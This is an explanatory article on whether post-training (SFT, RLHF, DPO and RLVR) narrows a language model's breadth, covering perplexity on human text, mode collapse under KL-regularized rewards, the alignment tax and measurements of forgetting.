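# Does post-training narrow a language model? What is gained and lost in capability breadth

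## What post-training does to a text predictor, and what a loss of breadth would mean

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers usually build one in two phases. In pretraining, they train the network to continue text from a very large collection of web pages, books, articles and code. This produces a base model. In post-training, they train the base model further so that it behaves as an assistant, a step-by-step reasoner or a specialist in some field. The chatbots and coding agents that people use have gone through both phases.

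Many researchers and users suspect that post-training makes a model better at a limited range of work but worse at imitating books and web pages in general. This suspicion is hard to check because "worse" and "narrower" can each mean several things, and people often cite evidence for one meaning as evidence for another.

### Next-token prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it outputs a probability for every token that might come next. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the task as predicting which tokens are likely to follow, assuming that the sequence comes from the same distribution as the public text of the internet. To produce a page of writing, a program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence, and repeats the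 process with the longer sequence.

This procedure doesn't limit the network to one genre. Legal vocabulary and numbered paragraphs are likely to follow the opening lines of a court ruling, while misspellings and replies from other owners are likely to follow the opening lines of a forum thread about a broken dishwasher. To predict both kinds of text well, a network has to learn what distinguishes them, including who seems to be writing and for what reader. A large model's training data includes novels, screenplays, biographies, interview transcripts and news reports, and Shanahan and colleagues attribute the model's wide range of characters to that mixture.

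In 2022 writers on LessWrong, an online forum about AI and rationality, described this picture by calling the base model a simulator and the characters and documents it produces simulacra. They compared the model to the laws of physics, which govern both players in a chess match without being on either side. A base model can likewise continue a dialogue between two people who want opposite things. On this view, a base model has no single level of skill at arithmetic, because its answers depend on the text it is continuing. It should produce correct sums when continuing a careful textbook and wrong ones when continuing a weak pupil's homework, and a better predictor will reproduce the pupil's mistakes more accurately.

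Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this picture with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chat system to think of an object, asks it yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks for the answer. The system names an object that fits all its replies. If the user regenerates that last reply, the system sometimes names a different object that fits equally well. Each reply had ruled out some of the model's possible continuations, but the model had not settled on an object before naming one.

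Pretraining scores the model's predictions with log loss. The loss for each token of the training text is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. If the model gave the next two tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the losses are ln 2 ≈ 0.69 and ln 8 ≈ 2.08, and their average is 1.39. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, here e^1.39 ≈ 4. The model did as well as one that spreads its probability evenly over four tokens at every step, so lower perplexity means better prediction.

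Another model gave the same two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01. Its losses are 0.11 and 4.61, the average is 2.36, and the perplexity is about 10.5. It gave the first token a much higher probability than the first model did, and the plain average of its two probabilities is higher (0.455 against 0.31), yet its perplexity is more than twice as high. This is because the loss is logarithmic, so it becomes very large when a model gives almost no probability to a token that occurs. A model that concentrates its probability on a few continuations can therefore write excellent text of its own and still predict other people's text badly.

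### From predictor to assistant

A base model does not reliably answer questions. It may follow a question with nine more, because quiz pages list questions one after another. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) attributed the problem to the training objective, because predicting the next token on a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. At OpenAI, they trained the base model GPT-3 to follow instructions and called the result InstructGPT.

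The mildest remedy is to change the text the model continues and leave the network alone. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) wrote a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 fictional conversations with a helpful assistant. A base model that continues this prompt produces an assistant's replies. The researchers then trained a model to give the same probabilities without the prompt as it had given with it, by minimising the KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another) between the two. This is about the simplest form of post-training, and it shows why a loss of breadth is plausible, because training builds into the network a restriction to one kind of document that the prompt imposed only while it was present.

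Developers now rely mainly on four methods, usually in combination.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to predict example responses token by token, using the same loss as pretraining on web pages. For this stage of InstructGPT's training, Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors, who wrote responses to about 13,000 prompts.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on its own responses instead of a target text. People rank several responses to the same prompt, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict their rankings. The language model then generates responses, and training raises the probability of those that the reward model scores highly. Ouyang and colleagues used rankings for 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and another 31,000 prompts for the reinforcement learning. Developers commonly subtract from the reward a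 penalty for drifting away from the starting model, measured by KL divergence.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same goal but does without the reward model. It trains the language model directly on pairs of responses, one that people preferred and one that they rejected, and makes the preferred response more probable relative to the other. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) showed that this requires only an ordinary cross-entropy loss, of the kind used to train classifiers, and that the results match or beat those of RLHF with very little tuning.

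Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces RLHF's reward model with a checker, such as a unit test for a program or the known answer to a mathematics problem. The model earns a reward only when its response passes. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), an open post-training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, introduced the name.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the institute trained its later Olmo 3 models. They trained first on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of broad text, then on 100 billion tokens of selected material in a stage called midtraining, and then on long documents. SFT, DPO and RLVR followed in that order. The midtraining material included instructions and worked-out reasoning to prepare the models for post-training. A recent base model may therefore already behave somewhat like the assistant it will become. Comparing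 such a model with its post-trained version could understate how much the whole process has narrowed it, relative to a network trained on raw text alone.

### The claim under test

Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Predicting vs. Acting* that models lose some of their ability to predict arbitrary documents when RLHF turns them into systems that act towards goals. They support this with perplexity measurements on several model families. They suspect that the trade-off is fundamental, because a system that writes a long, coherent answer needs its own next steps to be predictable, while a good predictor of human text has to preserve the uncertainty in that text. If they are right, adapting a model to useful tasks will tend to narrow it whatever the method.

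Less formal versions of the idea had circulated earlier. Shanahan and colleagues remark that the training that makes chat systems safer can also reduce a model's creativity. In simulator terms, Jozdien (2022), in *[ASoT] Finetuning, RL, and GPT's world prior*, proposed that fine-tuning data works as evidence about which world the text comes from. The example was text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model fine-tuned on polite and uncontroversial text. When users asked it whether bugs are real, it often equivocated with great confidence, which ordinary web pages don't do. Jozdien thought the fine-tuning had shifted the model towards worlds full of hedging and courtesy, and had also narrowed the range of worlds it simulated, so that after a jarring interruption the text soon drifted back to its usual tone. Jozdien proposed this with "middling confidence", based on a few striking outputs.

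Post-training can shift a model's output without narrowing it. A model that has moved from forum posts to polite prose might write polite prose as varied as its forum posts were, or it might produce only a handful of stock paragraphs. Its perplexity on forum posts will be higher in both cases, so we can't use that measure alone to distinguish shifting from narrowing.

People disagree about what a post-trained model is, and this disagreement underlies the claim that post-training narrows it. One view is that it is a text predictor with a thin layer on top. On this view, pretraining contributes most because it supplies the concepts, and post-training mainly selects a character that the base model could already play. Before language models, reinforcement learning achieved little in domains as open as everyday language, because a system that behaves at random almost never earns a reward to learn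 from. Pretraining also gives a correction at every token, whereas reinforcement learning often gives a single score for an answer of a thousand tokens or more. The training time for Olmo 3 fits this view. Base training of the 32-billion-parameter model took about 47 days and the initial post-training about 9. Ettinger and colleagues later continued the reinforcement learning for 21 more days on 224 processors, using roughly a ninth of the processor time of base training.

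The rival description is that the model is a reinforcement-learning system that merely started from a text predictor. A checker can reward a program or a proof that no human has written, so the result need not be limited to the level of the people who wrote the training text. Pretraining also no longer always uses more computing power than post-training. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that the company scaled up reinforcement learning 20-fold on the same pretrained model, and that post-training its coding model took more computing power than pretraining the base model had.

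Neither the amount of compute nor the number of scores tells us much about how far post-training changes a model. Reinforcement learning uses much of its compute to generate attempts, so heavy compute use need not mean a large change. Counting scores understates what the model can learn, because the single score for an answer adjusts the probabilities of all its tokens. Results from a coding specialist may also be a poor guide to general assistants. If post-training makes only a shallow change to the text predictor, its original abilities should remain, and a suitable prompt or a little training should recover them. If reinforcement learning has changed the network extensively, some of those abilities may be permanently lost.

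### Four meanings of breadth

In the most literal sense, breadth is the ability to predict arbitrary text. Researchers test it by measuring the model's perplexity on documents that people wrote, such as encyclopedia articles or news stories. The model only has to give a reasonable probability to whatever the author wrote next, including an odd word or a wrong date, and doesn't generate any text itself.

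Output diversity is how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ from sample to sample. A model asked for a short story a hundred times may write a hundred different stories, or it may repeat the same story about a lighthouse keeper with different names. Researchers now study this as a problem of its own. For instance, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) tracks it across 13 versions of Olmo 3 from different stages and branches of training.

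Steerability is how well a model adopts the style, viewpoint or distribution that a prompt asks for. It can be high even when default diversity is low. For example, a model might open every story the same way without guidance but still write a convincing sea shanty on request. Steerability also involves different skills. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT followed explicit constraints in an instruction more reliably than GPT-3 did, but following a constraint is a different skill from answering a survey question in the same proportions as a town's residents would.

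Developers usually report competence across tasks, or how many different kinds of problem a model can solve. Lambert and colleagues evaluated Tülu 3 on knowledge recall, reasoning, mathematics, coding, instruction following, chat and safety, but not on whether it could continue a nineteenth-century novel in the author's style. A model could improve on all of these skills while its perplexity on novels rose, and the developer's results would not show the loss.

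Competence also depends partly on diversity when a model gets several tries. Researchers often report pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of k sampled attempts solves. Varied attempts help raise pass@k, since repeating a wrong answer ten times solves no more problems than giving it once. A model can therefore become more reliable on its first attempt but gain less from the next nine.

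Gains and losses turn up side by side even within task scores. Lambert and colleagues published results for the largest Tülu 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, after each stage of its training:

| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat quality (AlpacaEval 2) | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 82.4 | 85.0 | 86.0 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
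| Coding, pass@10 (HumanEval) | 95.7 | 97.2 | 95.9 |
| Safety, average of six tests | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |

DPO raised the chat score by 19 points and lowered the mathematics score by 3.5. RLVR, which trains on problems with checkable answers, then raised the mathematics score above its level before DPO. Someone who looked only at the middle column could report either great success or damage, depending on which score they chose. The small changes in coding and safety may be little more than noise.

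### Three meanings of loss

Researchers call it forgetting when a model, after further training, does worse on something it could do before, whatever the cause. The opposite is backward transfer, an improvement on items the model used to fail. A model's average score can stay the same despite plenty of both, if it now fails some questions it used to solve and solves an equal number it used to fail.

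A drop in breadth may reflect only a changed default. The assistant answers in tidy paragraphs where the base model would have rambled, but it will ramble if a user explicitly asks it to. Such a model's abilities have changed little, but the new default still matters in practice because most users don't ask for anything different.

A hidden ability no longer shows in normal use, and a plain request may fail to produce it, but it returns with a different prompt or after brief training. Post-training can make an existing ability easier to reach. GPT-3 could already summarise code and answer questions about it, but only with careful prompting. InstructGPT did so when simply told to, even though such instructions were very rare in its fine-tuning data. Ouyang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had generalised the notion of following instructions. The same training could conceivably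 hide other abilities.

An ability is erased when the network no longer contains the information that supported it, so the model would have to relearn it from scratch. This is the most serious kind of loss and the hardest to prove. If fifty prompts fail to elicit the ability, another prompt might still work. If the model can do the task after brief training, the training may have uncovered the old ability or taught a new one. A fair test needs a comparison, for example with a similar network that never had the ability and trains on the same examples. If the post-trained model learns much faster, something useful probably survived.

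Li and colleagues raise this problem for text prediction, asking whether the skill is still hidden in the weights of RLHF models. They trained base and RLHF models further on the kinds of text they had tested, and the RLHF models still predicted it less well. They conclude that recovering the skill is at least not trivial, and leave open whether the information is gone. The experiment can't support a stronger conclusion, because longer or different training might have closed the gap.

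### Unwanted abilities and the alignment tax

The internet contains spam, abuse and confident mistakes, and a good predictor of internet text predicts them too, so some of what post-training removes is behavior that nobody wanted in an assistant. In tasks such as summarization, where the answer should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respect, but did not improve significantly on two tests of social bias. The contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

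Part of this improvement can look like damage when measured by perplexity, because a model that gives low probability to insults will predict an insulting forum thread badly. Some of these losses matter. A novelist may need a convincing bully, and the developer of a spam filter may want a thousand realistic examples of spam. Both would be better served by a model that avoids such text by default than by one that can no longer produce it. Unwanted text is also hard to separate from wanted text. Ouyang and colleagues cite earlier work in which making models less toxic also made them worse at modelling text from under-represented groups, because the training data associated those groups with toxic language.

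The alignment tax is the usual name for the capability a model loses when it is trained to be helpful and safe. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the term to an August 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, in which he credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano used it more generally, for any loss "that I incur if I insist on alignment" instead of simply taking the most competent system available. Askell and colleagues applied the term to language models two years later. Their long assistant prompt lowered the scores of small models, which it seemed to confuse, but lowered those of large models little or not at all, even at writing code. A prompt does not change the network, so this result offers only limited reassurance about RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues then used the term for InstructGPT's declines on certain public benchmarks.

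The alignment tax covers only part of the loss of breadth discussed here. If a developer uses RLVR to train a base model in mathematics, and the model's fiction becomes flat and repetitive, the model has lost breadth through training unrelated to safety.

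## What the training objectives predict

Each of the main post-training methods pushes a model's probabilities towards a target that researchers can calculate. The target shows how narrow the model would become if training reached it exactly. Any further narrowing must come from other causes, such as the limits of the network or chance variation in training.

### The floor under log loss

Suppose that human text follows a probability distribution P and that a model gives the same texts probabilities Q. The model's expected log loss is the average of −ln Q(x) over texts x drawn from P. Adding and subtracting ln P(x) splits this average in two:

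expected log loss = H(P) + KL(P‖Q)

H(P) is the entropy of the text, the average of −ln P(x). Even a model that knew the true probabilities would have this much loss, because what people write is not entirely predictable. KL(P‖Q) is the KL divergence from the text distribution to the model, the average of ln(P(x)/Q(x)). It is never negative, and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) uses this identity to show that no amount of data or computing power can bring the loss below the entropy.

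If a model's probabilities already matched human text, any change to them would make it worse at predicting that text, even if the change improved the model in other ways, such as by making it more honest or better at arithmetic.

Real base models don't match human text perfectly, so further training, even reinforcement learning, could in principle improve their predictions. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives an example where the reward is positive for outputs the starting model produces too rarely and negative for those it produces too often. Training on that reward recovers the correct distribution exactly. But developers reward answers that are correct or please people, and there is little reason to expect such rewards to correct a model's errors about how people write.

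### The target of reward training

With reward as the only consideration, the best strategy is to produce the highest-scoring text every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and the training explored every possible text. The usual remedy is the penalty for drifting away from the base model. Training then maximises

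average reward − (1/β) × KL(Q‖base)

where β sets the strength of the reward relative to the penalty. A larger β means a weaker pull towards the base model. (Many papers use the letter β for the penalty's coefficient, which is the inverse of β here.) The best possible model for this objective is

Q*(x) = base(x) × exp(β × reward(x)) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute Q* into the objective, which becomes (1/β) × (ln Z − KL(Q‖Q*)). Z doesn't depend on the model being trained, so the objective is highest when the remaining divergence is zero, and that happens only when Q equals Q*. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian updating, with the base model as the prior belief and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. DPO aims at the same optimum.

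Take two continuations that are equally likely in human text, and a base model that gives each of them a probability of 1/2. One earns a reward 0.1 higher than the other. The formula multiplies its odds by exp(0.1β):

| β | Split between the two | KL from human text to model | Perplexity on human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 50 to 50 | 0 | 2 |
| 10 | 73 to 27 | 0.12 | 2.26 |
| 50 | 99.3 to 0.7 | 1.81 | 12.3 |

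At β = 50 the model almost always writes the better continuation, which a user may well want. But people write the other continuation half the time, and the model's loss on each of those is about 5.

This example treats each continuation as a single token. If each were a 100-token paragraph, the extra loss of 1.81 would be spread over 100 predictions and raise perplexity per token by only about 2%. A model's writing can therefore become very one-sided while its perplexity on long documents barely changes.

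The same algebra gives the increase in loss for any reward. If the base model matched human text, its expected loss rises by the logarithm of the average of exp(β × reward), minus β times the average reward, with both averages taken over human text. For small β, this is roughly β²/2 times the variance of the reward. The increase therefore depends on how much the reward varies among things that people write. A reward that separates cheerful from gloomy prose could raise the loss a lot, while one that only separates sense from gibberish barely raises it, because people rarely write gibberish.

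Korbak and colleagues also describe a target that gives zero probability to one kind of text, such as any text with a swear word, and keeps the relative probabilities of all other texts. If 2% of human texts contain swearing, a model that matches this target predicts the other 98% slightly better than before. Its loss on the 2% is infinite, so its average loss is infinite too, although it can still write almost everything it could before.

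### Concentration on a few answers

Korbak and colleagues credit the KL penalty with preserving the original model's fluency and diversity. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, agree about the formula but show that its optimum has very little diversity at common settings. Their example uses a penalty coefficient of 0.001, which corresponds to β = 1,000. If two answers start out equally likely and differ in reward by 0.1, the better one ends up e^100 times as likely (more than 10^43), so the penalty does practically nothing to preserve the other.

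β also settles contests between a common answer and a better but rarer one. In one of their simulations, an answer with reward 0.75 starts out almost seven times as likely as an answer with reward 1. The formula puts the switch in preference at β ≈ 7.6, and in the simulation the rarer answer did overtake the common one between β = 6.7 and β = 10.

RLVR often gives every correct answer the same reward. The exponential factors then cancel, so correct answers keep exactly the ratios they had in the base model, whatever the value of β. If the base model produces one valid proof 15 times as often as another, the ideal trained model does too. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure of diversity. The formula implies that training won't add variety among correct answers, but it gives no reason to expect that variety to shrink.

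In practice, the range of answers can shrink anyway. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to output a random integer that was either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model settled on a single answer, usually 1, which the base model already favored. The optimum of the training objective can't explain all of this, because it preserves the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s, while some runs settled on 2. Chance during training probably explains the rest, since an answer that happens to come up more often is reinforced more often.

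*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure towards mode collapse to maximising average reward, with the KL penalty only opposing that pressure. Its proposed fix divides each outcome's reward by its probability, so that rare successes count for more. GX-Chen and colleagues instead raise the reward of good but unlikely answers until the target distribution gives all good answers equal probability. With this change, many of their runs learned to produce 1 and 2 about equally often.

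Neither fix would make a model a good predictor of human text. Suppose people choose between two good continuations 90% and 10% of the time. A model that splits its probability evenly between them produces more diverse output than one that matches the human split, but it predicts less well, with a perplexity of 2 rather than about 1.38.

For public opinion, the proportions of answers matter. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) considers a question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. A standard reward model that learned this split perfectly would give the first answer a reward about 0.04 higher. A language model that only maximised reward would give the first answer every time. With the KL penalty and a base model that gives both answers equally often, the formula gives a split of 51 to 49 at β = 1, about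 88 to 12 at β = 50, and 98 to 2 at β = 100.

The base model usually favors some answers over others, and this bias multiplies with the reward's. If 70% of people prefer apples to oranges and the base model already names apples four times as often, the trained model names apples about 90% of the time at β = 1. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, in which minority views almost disappear, preference collapse. They show that neither a perfect reward model nor replacing KL with other divergences of the same family prevents the bias.

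Removing the base model's influence altogether can leave nothing to steer a model away from meaningless text. When Xiao and colleagues did this with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, its perplexity on its own output was over 2,300, against about 7 with the ordinary penalty. They had to bring the base model back to mark which responses counted as language. That version matched the reward model's preferences better than ordinary RLHF did, though still imperfectly.

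### Supervised fine-tuning copies its data

The identity for log loss applies directly to SFT, with the fine-tuning examples in place of human text in general. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) proves that minimising the loss is the same as minimising the KL divergence from the examples to the model, because the entropy of the examples is fixed. The ideal model reproduces the examples in their original proportions. If a tenth of them are in verse, the loss grows without limit as the model's probability for verse approaches zero.

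If the examples contain the two continuations from the table in equal numbers, SFT preserves the 50-50 split. If the people who wrote the examples chose the first continuation 95% of the time, the model learns to do the same, and its perplexity on human text rises from 2 to about 4.6, a larger increase than reward training causes at β = 10. SFT data often has only one response per prompt. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, note that the ideal model then gives that response a probability of 1. Real models give it a lower probability, partly because they have to generalise across many prompts.

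Textbooks often contrast the methods by the direction of the KL divergence they minimise. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes SFT as minimising forward KL, which averages over the target distribution and penalises a model for missing any part of it. Reinforcement learning minimises reverse KL, which averages over the model's own outputs and penalises it less for missing part of the target. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2026) blames this weaker penalty for the diversity that reasoning models lose in reinforcement learning.

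GX-Chen and colleagues object that the direction matters only when a model is too inflexible to match the target, because a flexible model reaches the same target either way. If the target itself is narrow, they argue, changing the direction won't help. This holds for training that runs to the optimum. Real training stops earlier, and by then a model may have stopped producing some good answers that the target includes, so both explanations could be partly right.

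### Acting and predicting

The formulas so far describe particular training methods, but the conflict that Li and colleagues see between acting and predicting would arise under any method. Setting up a comparison in the first paragraph of an essay is pointless if the third paragraph may change the subject. But if half of all writers would change the subject at that point, a good predictor should give that a probability of one half.

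Li and colleagues support this with reinforcement-learning theory, in which the value of a situation is the reward available now plus the expected value of the situations that follow. Planning is useless if chance alone decides what comes next. An agent that can choose its next situation does at least as well as one that faces the same options with more chance involved. Much of the chance in a language model's writing comes from its own sampling, and the model can reduce it by concentrating its probabilities on fewer options. Li and colleagues therefore expect training to draw models towards stock passages that have earned high rewards before. They call these passages anchor spans and argue that the spans work like an outline.

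Long answers make the problem worse because a base model conditions on its own mistakes. If one token in a thousand is wrong, a 1,000-token answer has a 63% chance of containing at least one error, and a model trained to produce plausible continuations may follow that error with similar ones.

The argument explains well why training would make a model more certain about its own text, but it is weaker as proof of a fundamental conflict, because human writers plan too. A perfect predictor of human essays would produce essays as coherent as the ones people write, and a base model whose essays become incoherent is partly predicting badly. A plan also doesn't have to be the same every time. A model could choose at random among ten outlines and then follow the chosen one closely, which would make each essay predictable from its opening while keeping the essays different from one another. The remaining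 conflict is about goals, because a predictor has to reproduce the failed proofs and dull stories that people write, whereas an agent trained to succeed should avoid them.

### One network, two contexts

Even that conflict arises only if the model has to act and predict in the same situation. A language model's probabilities depend on the preceding text, so it could behave as an assistant after a chat prompt and keep its old predictions for a page from a novel. The formulas allow this. In Dierking and colleagues' version, the optimum of reward training is defined separately for each prompt, and the objective averages only over the training prompts, so the target for a chat about tax returns doesn't constrain how the model continues a ghost story.

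The KL penalty has the same limit. It measures drift on the training prompts, so it doesn't directly protect the model's predictions for other text. That drift does help predict forgetting elsewhere, as a later section describes.

Li and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They argue that prompting a base model to act isn't enough, because prompts almost never specify the desired behavior fully and base models react too strongly to the last few words. This is a good reason to train an assistant rather than only prompt a base model, but it doesn't show that the assistant must lose the ability to predict how novels continue. They claim a necessary trade-off only "under fixed capacity", and they suggest that a future system could switch between a predicting model and an acting model. A single network with enough capacity could do this switching internally.

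It is unclear how much of a model's capacity the assistant role needs. Askell and colleagues used a long prompt to make a base model act as an assistant without further training, which suggests that the role needs little. Mathematical skill that the base model lacked might need more.

In theory, then, a loss of predictive accuracy is unavoidable only where the training applies, and experiments are needed to show how far the change spreads. In one measurement by Li and colleagues, RLHF models spread their probability over far fewer possible next tokens than base models did when continuing their own text, but over slightly more when given human text, which suggests a confined change. However, the RLHF models still predicted human text less accurately than base models did, so the change was not entirely confined to chat.

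Dierking and colleagues found that a change in a model's values spread easily to topics left out of training. They trained three models on multiple-choice questions to favor one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism over collectivism, and left out all questions about work and family. The models came to favor the trained side about as strongly on those two topics as on the others, and the preference also appeared when they answered in their own words. A network that learns from examples has to generalize somehow, and nothing in the training limited the change to the topics it covered. This finding doesn't establish whether a change in how a model predicts novels would spread in the same way.

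### Fine-tuning as reallocation

Majumdar gives a formal account of which tasks a model should get worse at when training concentrates on one task. It represents each task as a table of how strongly each output position depends on every other, given the prompt and the rest of the output. In code, most of these dependencies are local, while the last line of a poem may depend on the first. The similarity of two tasks, ρ, is the overlap between their tables, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for the same pattern.

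In this account, a network has a fixed capacity for representing patterns of dependence. Pretraining uses that capacity for the patterns that matter most across the whole mixture of tasks. Fine-tuning reallocates it to the patterns that matter for the new task, dropping some old ones and adding others. Performance on another task falls if the dropped patterns mattered more to that task than the added ones, and rises if they mattered less. Majumdar derives a limit on the damage proportional to √(1 − ρ²), where ρ measures how similar the two tasks are. The square root is 1 for unrelated tasks, 0.87 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.44 at ρ = 0.9, so the limit gives even fairly similar tasks only modest protection.

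The account also implies that specialisation is a poor trade-off for ambiguous tasks such as creative writing. Much of the loss on these tasks is entropy that no training can remove, so there is little to gain, while the possible damage to other tasks is no smaller.

These results rest on the strong assumption that the budget is fixed and fully used, so learning something new always means dropping something old. They also assume that the network learns like kernel regression, a simpler and well-understood statistical method. Finally, they assume that all tasks share one set of basic patterns and that fine-tuning uses a single task with nothing else mixed in. The proof gives only an upper limit on forgetting, which becomes looser as networks grow, so the actual forgetting could be much smaller or even zero. Majumdar did not test the prediction on fine-tuned models.

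The measure of similarity is also questionable, because it records which positions depend on each other but not what the words are. French and German news reports could therefore count as almost the same task. The limit would allow very little forgetting between them, even if a model lost much of its French vocabulary when trained only on German.

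## Measurements of how well models predict human text and behaviour

The most direct way to test whether post-training reduces a model's ability to predict arbitrary text is to compare the losses of a base model and its post-trained version on the same human writing. Researchers have done this with web pages, news stories and fiction, and with transcripts of psychology experiments, where the model has to predict what each participant chose.

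### Perplexity on human documents

In 2024 Li and colleagues compared perplexities for two base models that are now several generations old, Meta's Llama 2 and the first OLMo. They paired Llama 2 with two versions that they class as RLHF models, Llama 2 Chat and Tulu 2, and OLMo with one. They tested every pair on nine collections of text in four groups:

- **Pretraining text:** Wikipedia, the web collection C4 and scientific preprints.
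- **New text:** BBC news stories and preprints that appeared after the models' development.
- **Instruction data:** Humpback, a set of instructions with responses.
- **Chat data:** OASST1 and two sets of conversations from Anthropic, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness.

The RLHF models had higher perplexity than their base models in all four groups. This is unsurprising for web pages, since RLHF doesn't reward a model for predicting them. The increase on chat data is more interesting, because assistants are supposed to be good at these conversations. However, RLHF rewards a model for writing good replies, and recorded conversations may contain mediocre ones. They also contain the user's messages, which an assistant never has to write.

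Li and colleagues then trained both models in each pair further on the training portion of each collection. A gap remained, even on the instruction and chat data. They trained each model only once, so chance could have affected individual comparisons, but the direction of the gap was consistent.

*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) repeated the perplexity test on about 80 million words from Dolma, an open collection of web pages, code, academic papers, books and encyclopedia articles. *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models* (Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin, 2023) had earlier measured perplexity on the Natural Stories corpus as part of a study of reading times.

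| Base model | Post-training | Text | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | RLHF | Dolma | 9.86 | 13.91 | 41% |
| OLMo 2 7B | ending in DPO | Dolma | 9.80 | 12.76 | 30% |
| Llama 2 7B | RLHF | Natural Stories | 45.2 | 63.7 | 41% |
| Llama 2 70B | RLHF | Natural Stories | 37.6 | 52.1 | 38% |
| Falcon 7B | SFT | Natural Stories | 49.6 | 63.0 | 27% |
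| Falcon 40B | SFT | Natural Stories | 41.5 | 47.3 | 14% |

The figures for Natural Stories are much higher partly because Kuribayashi and colleagues gave the models only the earlier words of the same sentence as context. The percentage increases are easier to compare.

These increases are large by the standards of language modelling. On Dolma, the 13-billion-parameter base model had about 11% lower perplexity than the 7-billion-parameter one in both families. Post-training raised Llama 2's log loss by about three times as much as the larger size lowered it, and raised OLMo 2's by more than twice as much.

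OpenAI's models are an exception. On Natural Stories, text-davinci-002 had a perplexity of 38.2, against 44.8 for the GPT-3 model that Kuribayashi and colleagues compared it with. Its successor text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained with RLHF, scored 44.4. OpenAI may have built both from a different and better base model, so this comparison is weaker evidence about post-training than the others.

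An average over millions of words can also hide improvements. To find them, Tjuatja and Neubig combined a numerical description of each word's context with the probabilities that two models gave the word. They then grouped similar cases using a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each item as a combination of a few recurring features, and kept the groups where the two models clearly differed. The post-trained models did better on several features of dialogue and conversation, but on a broad mixture of text the losses outweighed the gains.

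### Topic, style and facts

Higher perplexity on web pages could mean that a model has lost knowledge of the world, or only that it now expects a different kind of document. Zhang and Wu (2024) found a way to separate these two explanations in *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning*. They studied domain fine-tuning rather than assistant training, continuing ordinary next-token training of GPT-2 XL and two sizes of Llama 2 on up to a million biomedical abstracts from PubMed.

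To see what changed, they had ChatGPT rewrite 1,000 abstracts and 1,000 web pages, altering one property at a time. For instance, one rewrite turned an abstract about a rare tumour into a passage about financial fraud with the same structure. Another kept the medical content but used chatty language, and a third kept the topic and style but scrambled the medical terms so that the facts were wrong. The researchers also asked for a rap version.

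Comparing a model's losses on the original and the rewrite gives its preference for one property over another. For style, this is

log [p(academic) / p(casual)] ≈ average log p(original) − average log p(casual rewrite)

where both averages are over the same set of documents. If fine-tuning raises this number, the model has become more inclined to expect academic prose.

Shifts towards biomedical topics and academic style accounted for most of the improvement on PubMed and most of the deterioration on web pages. Changes in factual knowledge accounted for a small part of both. Probability fell more for styles further from the training data, so it fell more for the rap versions than for the casual ones.

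The models also learned topic and style differently from facts. The shifts in topic and style were strongest in the first ten tokens of a document, and most of the effect on those tokens appeared within 1,000 to 10,000 training documents. Training 0.02% of the model's parameters produced shifts comparable to training all of them. Factual learning was slower, more even across the document, and much weaker when few parameters could change. A higher learning rate, which makes each training step larger, strengthened the shifts in topic and style without teaching the model more facts.

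Zhang and Wu found the same general pattern in court opinions and customer reviews of car products. The shift in style was smaller for the reviews, which vary more in style than abstracts or court opinions do.

Their benchmark results suggest that a model's predictions can change a good deal with little loss of competence. After training on a million abstracts at the lowest learning rate, Llama 2 7B scored 46.5% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, compared with 46.6% before. At a learning rate about seven times higher, its MMLU score fell to 42.1%, and its score on a science test fell from 53.2% to 46.1%.

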